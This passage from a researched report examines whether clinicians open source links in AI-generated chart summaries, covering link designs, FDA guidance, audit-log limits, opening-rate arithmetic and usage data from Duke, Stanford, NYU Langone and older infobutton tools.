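# Whether clinicians open the source links in AI chart summaries

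## What a source link is and how its use is counted

An AI chart summary is a short summary of a patient's medical record, or chart, written by a large language model. Hospitals keep the chart in an electronic health record, the software their staff use to write notes, order tests and look up results. Reading the chart before or during care is called chart review. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent more than five minutes on each chart. A patient's chart can hold hundreds to thousands of notes, according to *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025).

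Many summary tools also show where their statements come from. A source-linked summary does this by linking statements to the notes or results they are based on. The source link is the clickable element, and the cited passage is the sentence, note or result it points to. Checking means comparing a statement with its source, or with other knowledge of the patient. A link can make that comparison quicker, but a clinician still has to do it.

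The summaries are already routine. Epic, a major American vendor of electronic health records, reported in early 2026 that clinicians used its Insights summary more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the level of November 2025. In August the company's head, Judy Faulkner, said more than 300 healthcare organizations were using its AI summaries (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*). Neither figure measures how many links clinicians opened.

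Clinicians read the summaries at different points in their work. Hackensack Meridian Health's staff notice *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) lists a "Patient Story" for new inpatients and summaries of notes and recent events for clinicians on rounds. For outpatients, the software summarizes past visits 36 hours before an appointment. *Summaries*, documentation from the rival vendor Oracle, describes separate summaries for planning the day's schedule and preparing for a visit, and others for a single medication, problem or past encounter.

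Other tools run only on request. At Duke University's health system, clinicians type an instruction such as "summarize this admission" into a program called Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 such tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months, of which 40.4% asked for a summary or synthesis. The University of Pennsylvania's Chart Hero, in testing as of January 2026, is a similar assistant with citations that lead to the underlying data.

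### From a statement to its source

Developers can produce a source link in more than one way. Verma and colleagues, who worked with heart failure patients, had the model extract items from selected notes under a fixed set of clinical headings. A further step turned the extracts into prose, with each sentence traceable to a source note. Alternatively, the model can write a statement and attach a marker that names the source, and the interface displays the marker as a clickable number.

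In both methods, the software supplies both the statement and the evidence for it, and it can get either one wrong. In May 2026 Scout's developers found a rare fault in which a component that gathers evidence could fail partway through a task, leaving the model to answer without support. They moved the evidence check to just before the final answer. Yeh and colleagues also report that a manual review of 187 Scout claims in an earlier trial found no fabricated content.

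The amount of work left for the reader depends on where the link leads. Oracle's documentation describes one source hyperlink per summary, which opens a view of all the sources behind it. Other hyperlinks in the same summary, on medications and problems, generate a further summary when selected. A count of source-link use in such a product would have to exclude clicks on these other links.

Verma and colleagues listed references at the foot of the summary, with each note's identifier, type and date. Physicians valued the references, but some asked to see the source by hovering over the text instead of scrolling to the bottom each time. Scout puts a citation next to each claim. Selecting the citation opens an "evidence card", a panel inside the tool that shows the source note or data point. Some click-to-inspect interfaces also highlight the cited sentence within its note.

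| Form of link | Steps to check one statement |
|---|---|
| One link for the whole summary | Open the source view, work out which source bears on the statement, find the passage, compare |
| Reference to a whole note | Find the reference, open the note, search it for the passage, compare |
| Link to a highlighted sentence | Click, read the sentence and the text around it, compare |
| Verbatim quote beside the statement | Read the quote, compare |

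The verbatim quote requires the least effort from the reader, who doesn't need to click anything. But a genuine quote may not fully support the claim beside it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often this happens. They gave fourteen language models 222 synthetic clinical questions, with relevant sections from four published guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. The researchers then checked in turn whether each claim had a citation, whether the quote appeared in the cited section, and whether the quote supported every part of the claim.

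Most models passed the early tests easily and did much worse on the last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did best, at 78.3%. When a quote fell short, the claim usually contained a detail that the quote lacked, and outright contradiction was rare. In one example, a model advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", while the quote gave the dose and the purpose but no starting week.

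Much of the missing evidence was in text the model had already read. When the researchers searched those sections for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A stricter instruction that quotes must cover every point also helped most models but did not close the gap. A language model did the grading, though its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

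These rates may not carry over to patient charts. Zhang and colleagues used published guidelines and questions that the guidelines could answer, which they describe as close to the best case. Notes in a chart repeat and contradict one another, which could make it harder to choose a sufficient quote. A hurried reader faces the same risk with charts, because they see authentic words from the source and may not notice that the words cover only half the sentence.

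### The clinician as the safeguard

Regulators and professional bodies rely heavily on clinicians to check AI-drafted text. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents relevant to AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In the 13 that addressed scribes directly, verification by the clinician was the central safeguard. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health expects clinicians to confirm that the notes are "true, accurate, and complete", and Ontario's privacy commissioner wants software to flag unreviewed text.

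Atiku objects that official sources agree on the duty to check but leave the time and method largely undefined. The "drafting fiction" of the title is the assumption that machine-written text stays a harmless draft until a clinician signs it. Atiku coded the documents alone and did not sample every jurisdiction, so the study describes a body of guidance and does not measure anyone's conduct. A clinician reviewing a scribe's note took part in the conversation and can compare the text with memory, but the reader of a chart summary may never have met the patient and so depends much more on the source link.

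Hospitals assign responsibility in the same way. Kahl and colleagues state that the physician must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on an error in it. They had ten physicians at UC San Diego Health try an early version of Epic's summary tool on recent patient records. One physician reported that a cardiology note described a patient's narrowed aortic valve as "severe" while the summary had "moderate". Opening a source link can expose an error like that.

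A fact missing from a summary has no link, so a clinician could open every link and still not learn that the patient was under assessment for a kidney transplant, one of the omissions the physicians described. In the 147 summaries with written comments, the reviewers coded 46 instances of missing information and only five of hallucinated or erroneous information. Some of the gaps arose because the tool ran on a 2023 model that could read only a small amount of text at once, but omitted facts have no links in any source-linked summary.

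US medical device law also addresses whether clinicians can check software's recommendations. Congress excluded decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not process medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The fourth condition, Criterion 4, is that the developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software.

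*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets these conditions. The agency issued the current version of this nonbinding guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing one from January 6. The FDA recommends that developers meet Criterion 4 by explaining in plain language how the software reached its output, showing the relevant patient information, and disclosing missing or corrupted inputs. It also recommends putting the most relevant material first and not overloading the reader. It says some developers may need usability testing to show that their design meets the criterion.

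In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails Criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The FDA connects this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or heeding contrary information, which researchers have also studied in experiments. The earlier guidance put the time limit under Criterion 3. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the move leaves the FDA's overall approach unchanged, and the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

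It is unclear how much of this applies to chart summaries. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among functions that can go unregulated if they also meet Criterion 4, but its two examples are software that recommends assessments before discharge and software that helps assemble discharge papers. Neither is a narrative summary of a chart. More importantly, Criterion 4 concerns what the developer intends the professional to be able to do, so a product could meet it with excellent links that hardly anyone opens. The FDA's reasoning also conflicts somewhat with clinical practice, since Kahl and colleagues recommend summaries as a starting point "when time is short", which is when the FDA expects review to suffer.

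### What the logs record

Finding out whether clinicians open the links requires a record of their clicks. The obvious place to look is the electronic health record's audit log, which *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes as a chronological account of who entered the system, when, from where and what they did. The review also notes that the log can serve as evidence in malpractice cases. Audit logs were originally meant to protect privacy, and *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* traces the requirement to keep them to the Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

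Epic's system logs each click that displays or changes patient data. According to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, each row of the log records the action, the time, the patient and the user. The actions are described broadly. In a sample from *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, one health worker's morning includes "CHART REVIEW NOTES" at 6:34:41 and "CHART REVIEW ENCOUNTER" at 6:36:27. A researcher can tell from these rows that the worker went to the notes, but not which sentence the worker was looking for or what prompted the search.

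Such a log may not show that a clinician used a source link in a summary panel. If the panel has already loaded the cited passage, displaying it may require no new request to the chart, and the log may then show only that the clinician opened the panel. If the link opens the note in the ordinary viewer, the log probably gains a row, but that row may look the same as one from a colleague who opened the note through the usual menu. Both points are inferences from the structure of the logs. A vendor could solve the problem by giving source links their own action code.

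The tool's own click log is a better way to count how often users open links. Scout's developers record each task as an event tied to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations. A researcher can use these events to count the links offered, which is the denominator of an opening rate. To count the links opened, the numerator, the researcher also needs an event for each evidence card a user opens, with the link's identity and the time. Recording the closing time as well would help distinguish a half-second glance from a minute's reading.

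Logs of either kind have known weaknesses. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a scoping review, found 22 articles in which researchers warned that logs miss clinical activity outside the record system, 13 in which they warned that logs may lack the detail to follow complex workflows, and 17 in which they argued that current measures may systematically underestimate use of the system. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes practical obstacles, including fields that are poorly documented and used differently across hospitals, and storage limits that can lead a hospital to delete the data before anyone requests it. The usual remedy is to observe clinicians at work and compare the observations with the log.

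Even a simple count can depend on the data source. Yeh and colleagues found 2,635 Scout users in the task logs and 2,534 in a separate session export for the same period. Nearly all of the difference came from the months before the system-wide launch, when record-keeping was less systematic.

### Three opening rates

An opening rate can be calculated per link, per summary or per user, and the choice changes the result a great deal. The rate per link is the number of links opened divided by the number shown. The rate per summary is the share of summaries in which a reader opened at least one link. The rate per user is the share of users who opened at least one link during the study.

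The rate of link use can vary widely depending on whether it is counted by link, summary or clinician. In an invented example, 100 clinicians read 1,000 summaries, each with ten links. They open 80 links, in 50 of the summaries, and only 12 of the clinicians open any. That is 0.8% of links, 5% of summaries and 12% of clinicians.

| Opening rate (invented data) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
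| Per link | 80 of 10,000 links | 0.8% |
| Per summary | 50 of 1,000 summaries | 5% |
| Per user | 12 of 100 users | 12% |

All three figures correctly describe the same 80 clicks, so a vendor could advertise 12% while a critic cites 0.8%. The rates also change for different reasons. If the developer doubles the number of links and clinicians click as often as before, the rate per link halves. The rate per user cannot fall during a study of a fixed group, because one click in six months is enough for a user to be counted.

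An average also may not show how much link use differs between clinicians. If each of the 100 clinicians in the example read ten summaries, the 12 who opened links read 120 in total and opened at least one link in 50 of them, or about 42%. The other 88 read 880 summaries and opened no links. The overall rate is 5%, but the hospital has a small group of fairly diligent checkers and a large group who never open the links.

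Real use is less even than this. At Duke, the most intensive fifth of users accounted for 59.0% of all tasks, so a few hundred people would largely determine any rate per summary or per link. A rate per user would be too low if it counted people who had never seen a summary, because they had no link to open. Duke made 8,306 accounts eligible at the system-wide launch, and 1,768 people used Scout for the first time in the following 29 days.

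For patients, the important number is how many wrong statements clinicians open the links for. Suppose each of the 10,000 links in the invented example belongs to a different statement, and one statement in ten is wrong. If clinicians choose their 80 links at random, they will on average open the links for 8 of the 1,000 wrong statements.

Clinicians are presumably more likely to check a statement that surprises them. Suppose this makes them five times as likely to open the link of a wrong statement as that of a right one. The 1,000 wrong statements then count as 5,000 against 9,000 for the right ones, so they receive 5,000/14,000, or about 36%, of the clicks, which is about 29 of the 80. In general, if clinicians open *n* links, a share *p* of statements is wrong, and clinicians are *k* times as likely to open the link of a wrong statement as that of a right one, the expected number of links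 opened for wrong statements is *n* × *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

Clinicians with good instincts about which links to open therefore reach more than three times as many wrong statements as they would by opening links at random, but 971 wrong statements still go unopened. Even if they clicked only on errors, they would reach only 80, because they make only 80 clicks. The example uses a one-in-ten error rate to keep the arithmetic simple. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of medical text summaries that found a hallucination rate of 1.47%. A lower error rate means fewer wrong statements in total, but opening 0.8% of links at random still reaches only 0.8% of them.

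### Clicks and checks

A clinician may also open the link for a wrong statement and still miss the error. The clinician may open it by accident and close the panel after a glance. The link may lead to the wrong passage, or to a long note in which the clinician never finds the right one. The cited passage may support only part of the statement, as in the aspirin example, and the clinician may take the whole as confirmed.

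A click log records the same event whether a reader notices an error or misses it, and readers can miss some errors even when they read carefully. During tests of a discharge summary task at Duke in April 2026, clinicians found that the model occasionally misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. The developers caught it before clinical use and told the model to copy medication information word for word.

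Clinicians can check a statement in the summary without clicking its source link. A physician who saw the patient last week can compare the statement with memory. Another might read a verbatim quote beside the statement or hover over a reference, and the log may record neither. Clinicians can also open the original note from the ordinary chart menu or ask the patient. Because some clicks also involve no real comparison with the source, the share of links opened can be higher or lower than the share of statements checked.

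How often clinicians open links is especially hard to interpret when they may already know the patient. A family doctor preparing for a tenth visit may open few links because they already know most of the statements are true. A doctor admitting a patient they have never met can't check the summary against memory, and Verma and colleagues describe this situation as common on admission. If that doctor opens few links, much of the summary probably goes unchecked, so the same low rate can indicate a more serious risk on a ward than in a clinic.

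Familiarity with the tool works differently from familiarity with the patient. A clinician who has read hundreds of summaries may have learned where the software tends to fail and check those places, or may have stopped checking because nothing went wrong in the last fifty. The two kinds of familiarity grow together in ordinary hospital data, since a clinician who has used a tool for six months has usually also seen many of the same patients again. A researcher can separate them by comparing how the same clinician treats summaries of new and returning patients in the same month. The audit log can help by showing whether the clinician had opened the patient's chart before.

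## Usage records from hospitals that run AI chart summaries

As of early December 2026, none of the accounts that Duke, Stanford, NYU Langone and the University of Pennsylvania have published of their AI chart tools reports what share of source links clinicians opened, whether per link, per summary or per user. The accounts do report how many people used the tools, how often, and how users rated the output. Vendors and hospitals may have link-opening rates in unpublished data, and a conference abstract may contain one.

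Software can count how often clinicians open source links. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* reports that physicians reviewing complex cases with a chart review tool opened 252 hyperlinks across 87 reviews, an average of 2.9 per review. The average was 5.8 for one case and 0.9 for another. The physicians were reviewing set cases to write a summary, so these figures can't be used to estimate link use in ordinary care, but they suggest that it varies a great deal with the patient.

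### What a monthly usage figure counts

The largest usage figure is the 16 million monthly uses Epic reported for its Insights summary. At that volume, each percentage point in the share of summaries where clinicians open a source link equals 160,000 summaries a month.

A recorded use may not mean that anyone read the summary. In NYU Langone's pilot of an earlier Epic tool, the summary appeared when the clinician opened the chart before a visit, so a count of displayed summaries would include some that the clinician scrolled past. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* reports that more than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI, but that figure also covers other products, including software that drafts notes from conversations.

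MarketScale's *Epic Is Turning Its EHR Into an AI Command Center* reports that 68% of respondents to an Epic survey said visit summaries had shown them details about patients that they would otherwise have missed. These summaries included notes from Care Everywhere, Epic's network for exchanging records between health systems. Clinicians can't check a detail against memory if it is new to them, so they have to open the source, ask the patient or accept the summary unchecked. The survey figure doesn't show which they did.

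### Duke: citations in the log, clicks unreported

Duke's Scout is the best-documented tool with a link on every claim. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes a pilot that ran from September 22 to December 31, 2025, partly alongside a randomized trial. In total, 213 people submitted 6,641 queries. The users included 82 faculty physicians, 48 residents and other trainees, and 23 nurses, and by the end about 70 people were using Scout each week. A language model classified 54% of the queries by purpose as broad summaries and chart review. Such answers tend to make many claims, so Scout probably gave users tens of thousands of links during the pilot.

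The researchers recorded each user's job title and specialty, the number and type of queries, and any feedback. They don't report how many evidence cards users opened, in the main text or the appendices. But according to the technical appendix, Duke logs all system interactions, so it may well have records of those clicks.

Users rated 277 answers, or 4.2% of the total, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 173 of these a 4 or a 5, and 39 a 1. The 4.2% measures how often users left feedback, not how often they checked sources. A clinician can open every card without leaving a rating, or give a 5 without opening any. Gao and colleagues also note that some low ratings were reports of a fault, so the scores reflect faults as well as satisfaction.

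The later, larger Scout study had more of the necessary data. Yeh and colleagues worked from an export with 214 columns, including a citation count that they used to help identify corrupted records. Duke therefore had the denominator for a per-link opening rate, at least for the tasks with a valid count, but the study reports neither the number of citations shown nor the number opened. The researchers used another column, session duration, to measure how long Scout took to respond (a median of 39.9 seconds), so it can't show how long anyone spent on the answer.

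The missing count matters because Duke's rules depend on users checking the output. Scout users can save prompts for reuse, and by August 2026 they had run 752 saved prompts 15,322 times. Only two of those prompts had passed approval for the whole health system. Before up to about five people may share a prompt, it must succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance more than 85% of the time across at least five patient cases. For a group of six to 20, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Duke requires no further evidence for a prompt that only its creator uses, on the grounds that the user validates the output each time.

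Leaving users to validate the output is sensible if they do it. Yeh and colleagues list the response, citations, cost, response time and feedback among the fields logged for each run of a saved prompt, but they do not mention card openings. They also acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the framework's thresholds. If a defect comes to light, Duke can use these records to find which users received a faulty answer, but it would also need records of card openings to find which of those users had looked at the evidence.

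Duke could also use Scout's records to study whether people check summaries less as they become familiar with the tool. Of 753 early users whom the researchers could follow into the next calendar month, 450 used Scout again. Of 342 whom they could follow to the sixth month, 157 used it in that month. If the card openings were added to these records, Duke could compare how the same person checked their first summary and their hundredth. The comparison would have to stay within individuals because some people would stop using Scout, and a change in who was using it could look like a change in habits.

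In a May 2026 survey of 100 Scout users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review, and some said Scout had found information they had missed in their own reading. Both experiences would give clinicians reason to trust the next summary a little more, which might change their habits. Duke did not link the survey answers to the task logs, so it is unknown whether the people who saved the most time opened the fewest cards.

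The University of Pennsylvania has released less about Chart Hero. In its first three months, Chart Hero produced more than 1,000 outputs for over 50 users, and 68% of the feedback was positive. As of January 2026, the team was evaluating how much time the tool saved.

### Stanford: heavy use without links

Stanford Medicine opened its assistant, ChatEHR, to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers on September 9, 2025. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report that 1,075 people completed the training and took part in about 23,000 sessions in the first three months. The Shah Lab's project page, *ChatEHR*, lists more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026.

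The interface apparently had no source links during the launch period, so these sessions can't be used to calculate an opening rate for that time. Shah and colleagues plan to add automatic citations that link facts to their exact places in the record. They also mention that users who knew consumer chatbots expected citations. The project page, last updated in August 2026, describes a window for questions, answers and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but doesn't mention citations.

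Clinicians could still check an answer by leaving the chat window and finding the note themselves. The training video told them to verify the output before using it in decisions. But finding the note takes more effort than clicking a link, and Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians did it.

To check the summaries for unsupported claims, the researchers took a 10% sample of sessions from September 9 to December 1, 2025, which contained 719 summaries. They split each summary into short overlapping pieces, retrieved up to 200 similar pieces of the patient's record for each one, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the record supported the facts. The model flagged an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which had no basis in the retrieved record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had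 at most one flagged claim.

In an earlier sample from the pilot, manual reviewers found that the errors mostly involved the order of events, mixed-up numbers such as laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, or care plans that the model had wrongly inferred. A link to the right passage would help a reader catch a wrong number or name quickly, but it would help less with a wrong sequence of events because the reader might need to compare several notes.

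The figure of 2.33 may be too high, because the automated judge also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues used Stanford's prompts with a different model, GPT-4.1, to check Scout's output from the trial. In five patient outputs, the model flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but people who read the charts found that 11 of the 17 were supported. If the same proportion of Stanford's flags were wrong, the average would fall to about 0.8 per summary. Five outputs are far too few to justify that correction, but they show how much the estimate depends on the judge's accuracy.

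About 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback, and 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive, yet half of the sampled summaries had at least two flagged claims. Many of the flags may have been wrong or about trivial details. Clinicians may also have approved summaries without noticing the errors. Shah and colleagues report the ratings and the error analysis separately, so readers cannot tell how clinicians rated the summaries with the most errors.

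Shah and colleagues warn that users may check AI-generated text less as they get used to it, and they recommend that hospitals monitor whether and how often users view source documents. Stanford already tracks measures such as how often staff open, view and copy the summaries or reports from its automations, which are fixed prompts that run on a schedule or when something triggers them. A count of sources opened would be a natural addition once the links exist.

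### NYU Langone: no flags for mismatched references

*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at NYU Langone that came closer to measuring whether clinicians used the references. In November 2024, 22 clinicians in outpatient practices began using Epic's summary tool. They had volunteered, and NYU Langone chose them because they had taken part in earlier digital projects. In a feedback panel, they could tick one or more of seven statements about each summary, including "The references did not match the information in the summary."

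Clinicians gave feedback on 444 summaries. They called 269 useful and accurate, said 86 were too short or missed important information, and flagged 13 for inaccurate or made-up information. They flagged none for mismatched references.

This zero may be because the references were right, or because clinicians opened too few to come across a bad one. A standard rule of thumb is that if *n* independent checks find no fault, the true fault rate is probably below about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Here *n* is the number of summaries whose references someone checked, which is unknown, and not the number with feedback, which is known.

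| Assumed share of summaries with references checked | Summaries checked | Highest mismatch rate consistent with no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 444 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 222 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 44 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 22 | 13.6% |

If clinicians checked the references in every summary, the absence of reported mismatches is strong evidence that mismatches were rare. If they checked them in one summary in 20, as many as one summary in seven could have contained a mismatch. The calculation also assumes that clinicians reported every mismatch they found, which is optimistic for an optional form. In the UC San Diego test, Kahl and colleagues found that physicians sometimes gave a summary a positive mark on the vendor's form and then criticized it in the free-text box.

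The 13 reports of inaccuracy may also indicate whether clinicians opened the references. One summary stated that a patient was not taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, when the patient was. If the clinician had opened the reference and found a note that listed the drug, the box for mismatched references would also have applied. But the reference might have led to an old note, written before the treatment began, which would have matched the summary even though the summary was wrong. This is a realistic possibility because outdated information was one of the main faults that Gao and colleagues found in their manual review of Scout's claims.

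NYU Langone's informatics leaders, Epic engineers and clinicians reviewed the 13 reports and found that several were mistaken because the clinician had overlooked information that the summary stated correctly. A clinician who had opened a working reference and read it carefully would probably have seen that the summary was correct, so it seems more likely that these clinicians relied on memory or an incomplete reading of the chart.

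It is also doubtful that the references were flawless. People checked 187 Scout claims by hand and found two that were true but lacked an appropriate citation. Scout is a different tool, and a fault rate of about 1% is low, but its five outputs averaged 37 claims each. At that length, a 1% rate would affect roughly three outputs in ten. The proportion would be lower for Epic's summaries, which were brief. Even so, having no mismatches in 444 summaries would be impressive. The simpler explanation is that clinicians rarely opened the references, though the pilot has no click data to confirm this.

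### Skipped notes and shorter reviews

NYU Langone also surveyed the clinicians after one month of use, and five of the 22 reported that they sometimes skipped full-length notes because of the summary. Nineteen rated the tool's accuracy as good or better, and 21 rated its safety that highly. Only 13 gave its completeness such a rating, which is a concern because clinicians who skip the notes are unlikely to find what the summary left out.

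The five clinicians may still have been checking the summaries. They could have opened the references for important statements, read the cited sentences and skipped the rest of the note, which would be a reasonable way to use a source-linked summary. The survey had no questions about how often they skipped notes or what they did instead. It also relied on enthusiasts describing their own habits, and some may not have wanted to admit to skipping anything.

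The time records are more objective but less informative about sources. Silberlust and colleagues used Epic Signal, the vendor's analytics on how clinicians spend time in the record, to compare the three months before launch with the three months after the launch month. For the 17 clinicians with complete data, average time in clinical review fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, which was not a statistically significant change (*P* = .22). Eleven clinicians became quicker and six became slower.

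Most of the time saved came from six clinicians who had spent more than 3.4 minutes per visit before the launch. Their average fell by 49 seconds, from 5:58 to 5:09, while the average for the other eleven went from 1:57 to 1:56. The difference between the groups was significant, but the researchers caution that it could partly reflect regression to the mean, because people with unusually long reviews in one period tend to have shorter ones in the next, whatever software they use. The pilot had no control group that could rule this out.

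A shorter review time doesn't show whether clinicians opened the sources, because the total combines several activities. Two clinicians could both spend the new average of 184 seconds and use the summary quite differently.

| Activity | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the summary | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Opening four cited passages | 0 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Reading other notes and results | 144 seconds | 96 seconds |
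| Total | 184 seconds | 184 seconds |

Clinician B checked four statements at their source and made up the time by reading less elsewhere. Clinician A opened no links but may have covered some of the same facts in the extra reading. If both had spent 202 seconds before the launch, an analyst would record the same 18-second saving for each. Longer reviews are just as ambiguous, since the six clinicians who slowed down may have been checking the summaries carefully. Silberlust and colleagues suggest the effort of evaluating AI output as one possible cause. They also suggest delays before the summary appeared, but the records did not include how long it took to generate.

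To tell these activities apart, a hospital needs records of individual events, including which links appeared in each summary and which ones clinicians opened. Recording a few more fields would make the clicks much easier to interpret.

| Log field | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Route to a note (source link, chart menu or search) | Whether the clinician used the link or found the note independently |
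| Times at which the summary appeared and each note opened | Whether the clinician read the note before the summary or after it |
| Identity of the cited note and of every note opened | Whether the clinician reached a cited source without using its link |
| Time for which the cited passage stayed on screen | Whether the clinician had time to read it |
| Number of patients scheduled that day | Whether link use falls as workload rises |

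A hospital without click data from its summary tool could still get partial evidence of checking from its ordinary audit log, by counting the notes that clinicians opened per visit before and after the launch. A sharp fall would suggest that they were relying on the summary instead of the notes. The count would miss cited passages that open inside the summary panel, so it could overstate the drop in checking, but it would still be more informative than time measurements.

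A randomized trial at UCLA would be a good place to make the comparison because it has the control group that NYU Langone lacked. According to its registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, researchers assigned 284 outpatient physicians either to Epic's chart summaries or to usual care for 90 days. They balanced the groups on earlier chart review time and other factors, which should limit the problem of regression to the mean. The main outcome is the physicians' rating of their own task load. Exploratory outcomes include time in the record, usability, professional fulfilment and patient experience.

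The registration for UCLA's study doesn't list link use as an outcome or report any results. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, gives a start date of February 2026 and marks the study as past its expected completion. UCLA plans to study whether physicians' knowledge of AI affects their adoption of the tool, and whether the tool's effects change from month to month. If the hospital has kept the audit logs, the researchers could compare how many notes physicians opened in each group and see whether any gap widened over the 90 days.

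## Records of link use in older clinical software

Hospitals put optional links into clinical software long before they had language models, and researchers at several hospitals logged what users did. The logs show which users habitually follow an optional link in the middle of other work, and whether a better design gets them to do it more often. They can't be used to work out how often clinicians open the links in AI summaries, because most of the older links served a different purpose.

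### Links to reference material

An infobutton is a link in the health record that leads to reference material outside it, such as a drug guide. When a clinician clicks it, a program called an infobutton manager offers resources that suit the context. Infobuttons are meant to help clinicians answer more of their questions. *Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment* reports that clinicians raise about one question for every two patients they see, and that more than 60% of these questions go unanswered.

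The number of questions clinicians have also limits how often they would use an infobutton. A clinician who sees 20 patients in a day has about ten questions, so about ten clicks would mean using an infobutton for every question. A source-linked summary can easily offer more than ten links for a single patient, so ten clicks a day would be very light use of those links.

Making the links quicker to use did not necessarily lead people to use them more often. In *Redesign of the Columbia University Infobutton Manager*, Cimino, Friedmann and colleagues watched people use the first version in a laboratory, fixed the problems they saw and repeated the test. The time between opening the manager and choosing a topic fell from 11.13 to 5.92 seconds. But 14 months of logs from actual use showed no appreciable change in how often users chose a topic.

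In a randomized trial at Intermountain Healthcare, Del Fiol, Haug and colleagues (*Effectiveness of topic-specific infobuttons*, 2008) gave one group of clinicians links to general overviews and the other group links to specific topics. An evidence review of the trial was titled *Topic-specific Infobuttons Reduce Search Time but their Clinical Impact is Unclear*. The difference between the two kinds of link is similar to that between a source link to a whole note and one to a highlighted sentence. A more specific link saves time for a clinician who has already clicked, but the Columbia logs are a reason to doubt that saved time alone will lead to more clicks.

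Visibility may matter more than speed. In *Information needs, infobutton manager use, and satisfaction by clinician type*, a laboratory case study by Collins, Currie and colleagues (2009), clinicians said they might use the infobutton more if it were more visible. That was only their prediction, but a team at Vanderbilt University examined the question in a working hospital system.

Clinicians used the Vanderbilt order-entry system to prescribe drugs and order tests. *Effect of CPOE user interface design on user-initiated access*, by Rosenbloom, Geissbuhler and colleagues, evaluated whether context-sensitive links on the ordering screen affected how often clinicians opened educational material and patient information that they seldom looked at. *The anatomy of decision support during inpatient care provider order entry (CPOE)*, by Miller, Waitman and colleagues (2005), describes the design.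 Links to drug information sat at the right-hand edge of the instructions for the order in progress, so a prescriber could see them while choosing how often to give a drug. Drawing on that evaluation, Miller, Waitman and colleagues conclude that screen design can significantly influence how often users follow educational links and read the material.

This fits with the Columbia result if the two teams changed different things. The Columbia redesign mostly helped people who had already opened the manager, while the Vanderbilt links were shown to people who had not looked for anything. If so, a summary tool that lists its references at the bottom could gain more from moving them than one that already puts a citation beside each claim.

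Even a prominent link is easy to ignore. Miller and colleagues rank six ways of giving clinicians advice by how disruptive they are, and links to further reading are the second least disruptive, after plain text on the screen. They also cite Boston researchers' observation that clinicians generally take the path of least resistance. For a prescriber partway through an order, that usually means finishing it without opening the link.

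Infobutton logs can also record what the clinician was looking at. *The contribution of observational studies and clinical context information* (Cimino, 2009) examined two years of log files from 3,483 known users for patterns in the resources people used in each context. A similar breakdown for source links could show whether clinicians check drug doses more often than, say, the dates of past operations.

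### HARVEST: notes opened in most sessions

Some older tools linked a summary to the patient's notes. HARVEST, at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, scans all of a patient's notes for medical problems and displays the problems as a word cloud, with the most important ones larger and nearer the top. Selecting a problem brings up the notes that mention it, and the tool highlights each mention when the user opens a note. The developers intended it for clinicians without time to read or even skim every earlier note.

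The most detailed log data come from *Can Patient Record Summarization Support Quality Metric Abstraction?*, in which Pivovarov, Coppleson and colleagues introduced HARVEST to ten nurses who read charts to report on the quality of care to disease registries. Most of them had to find more than 75 items per patient. The nurses opened a note in 72% of 222 logged uses of HARVEST. Most commonly, they went straight to a note without selecting a problem first.

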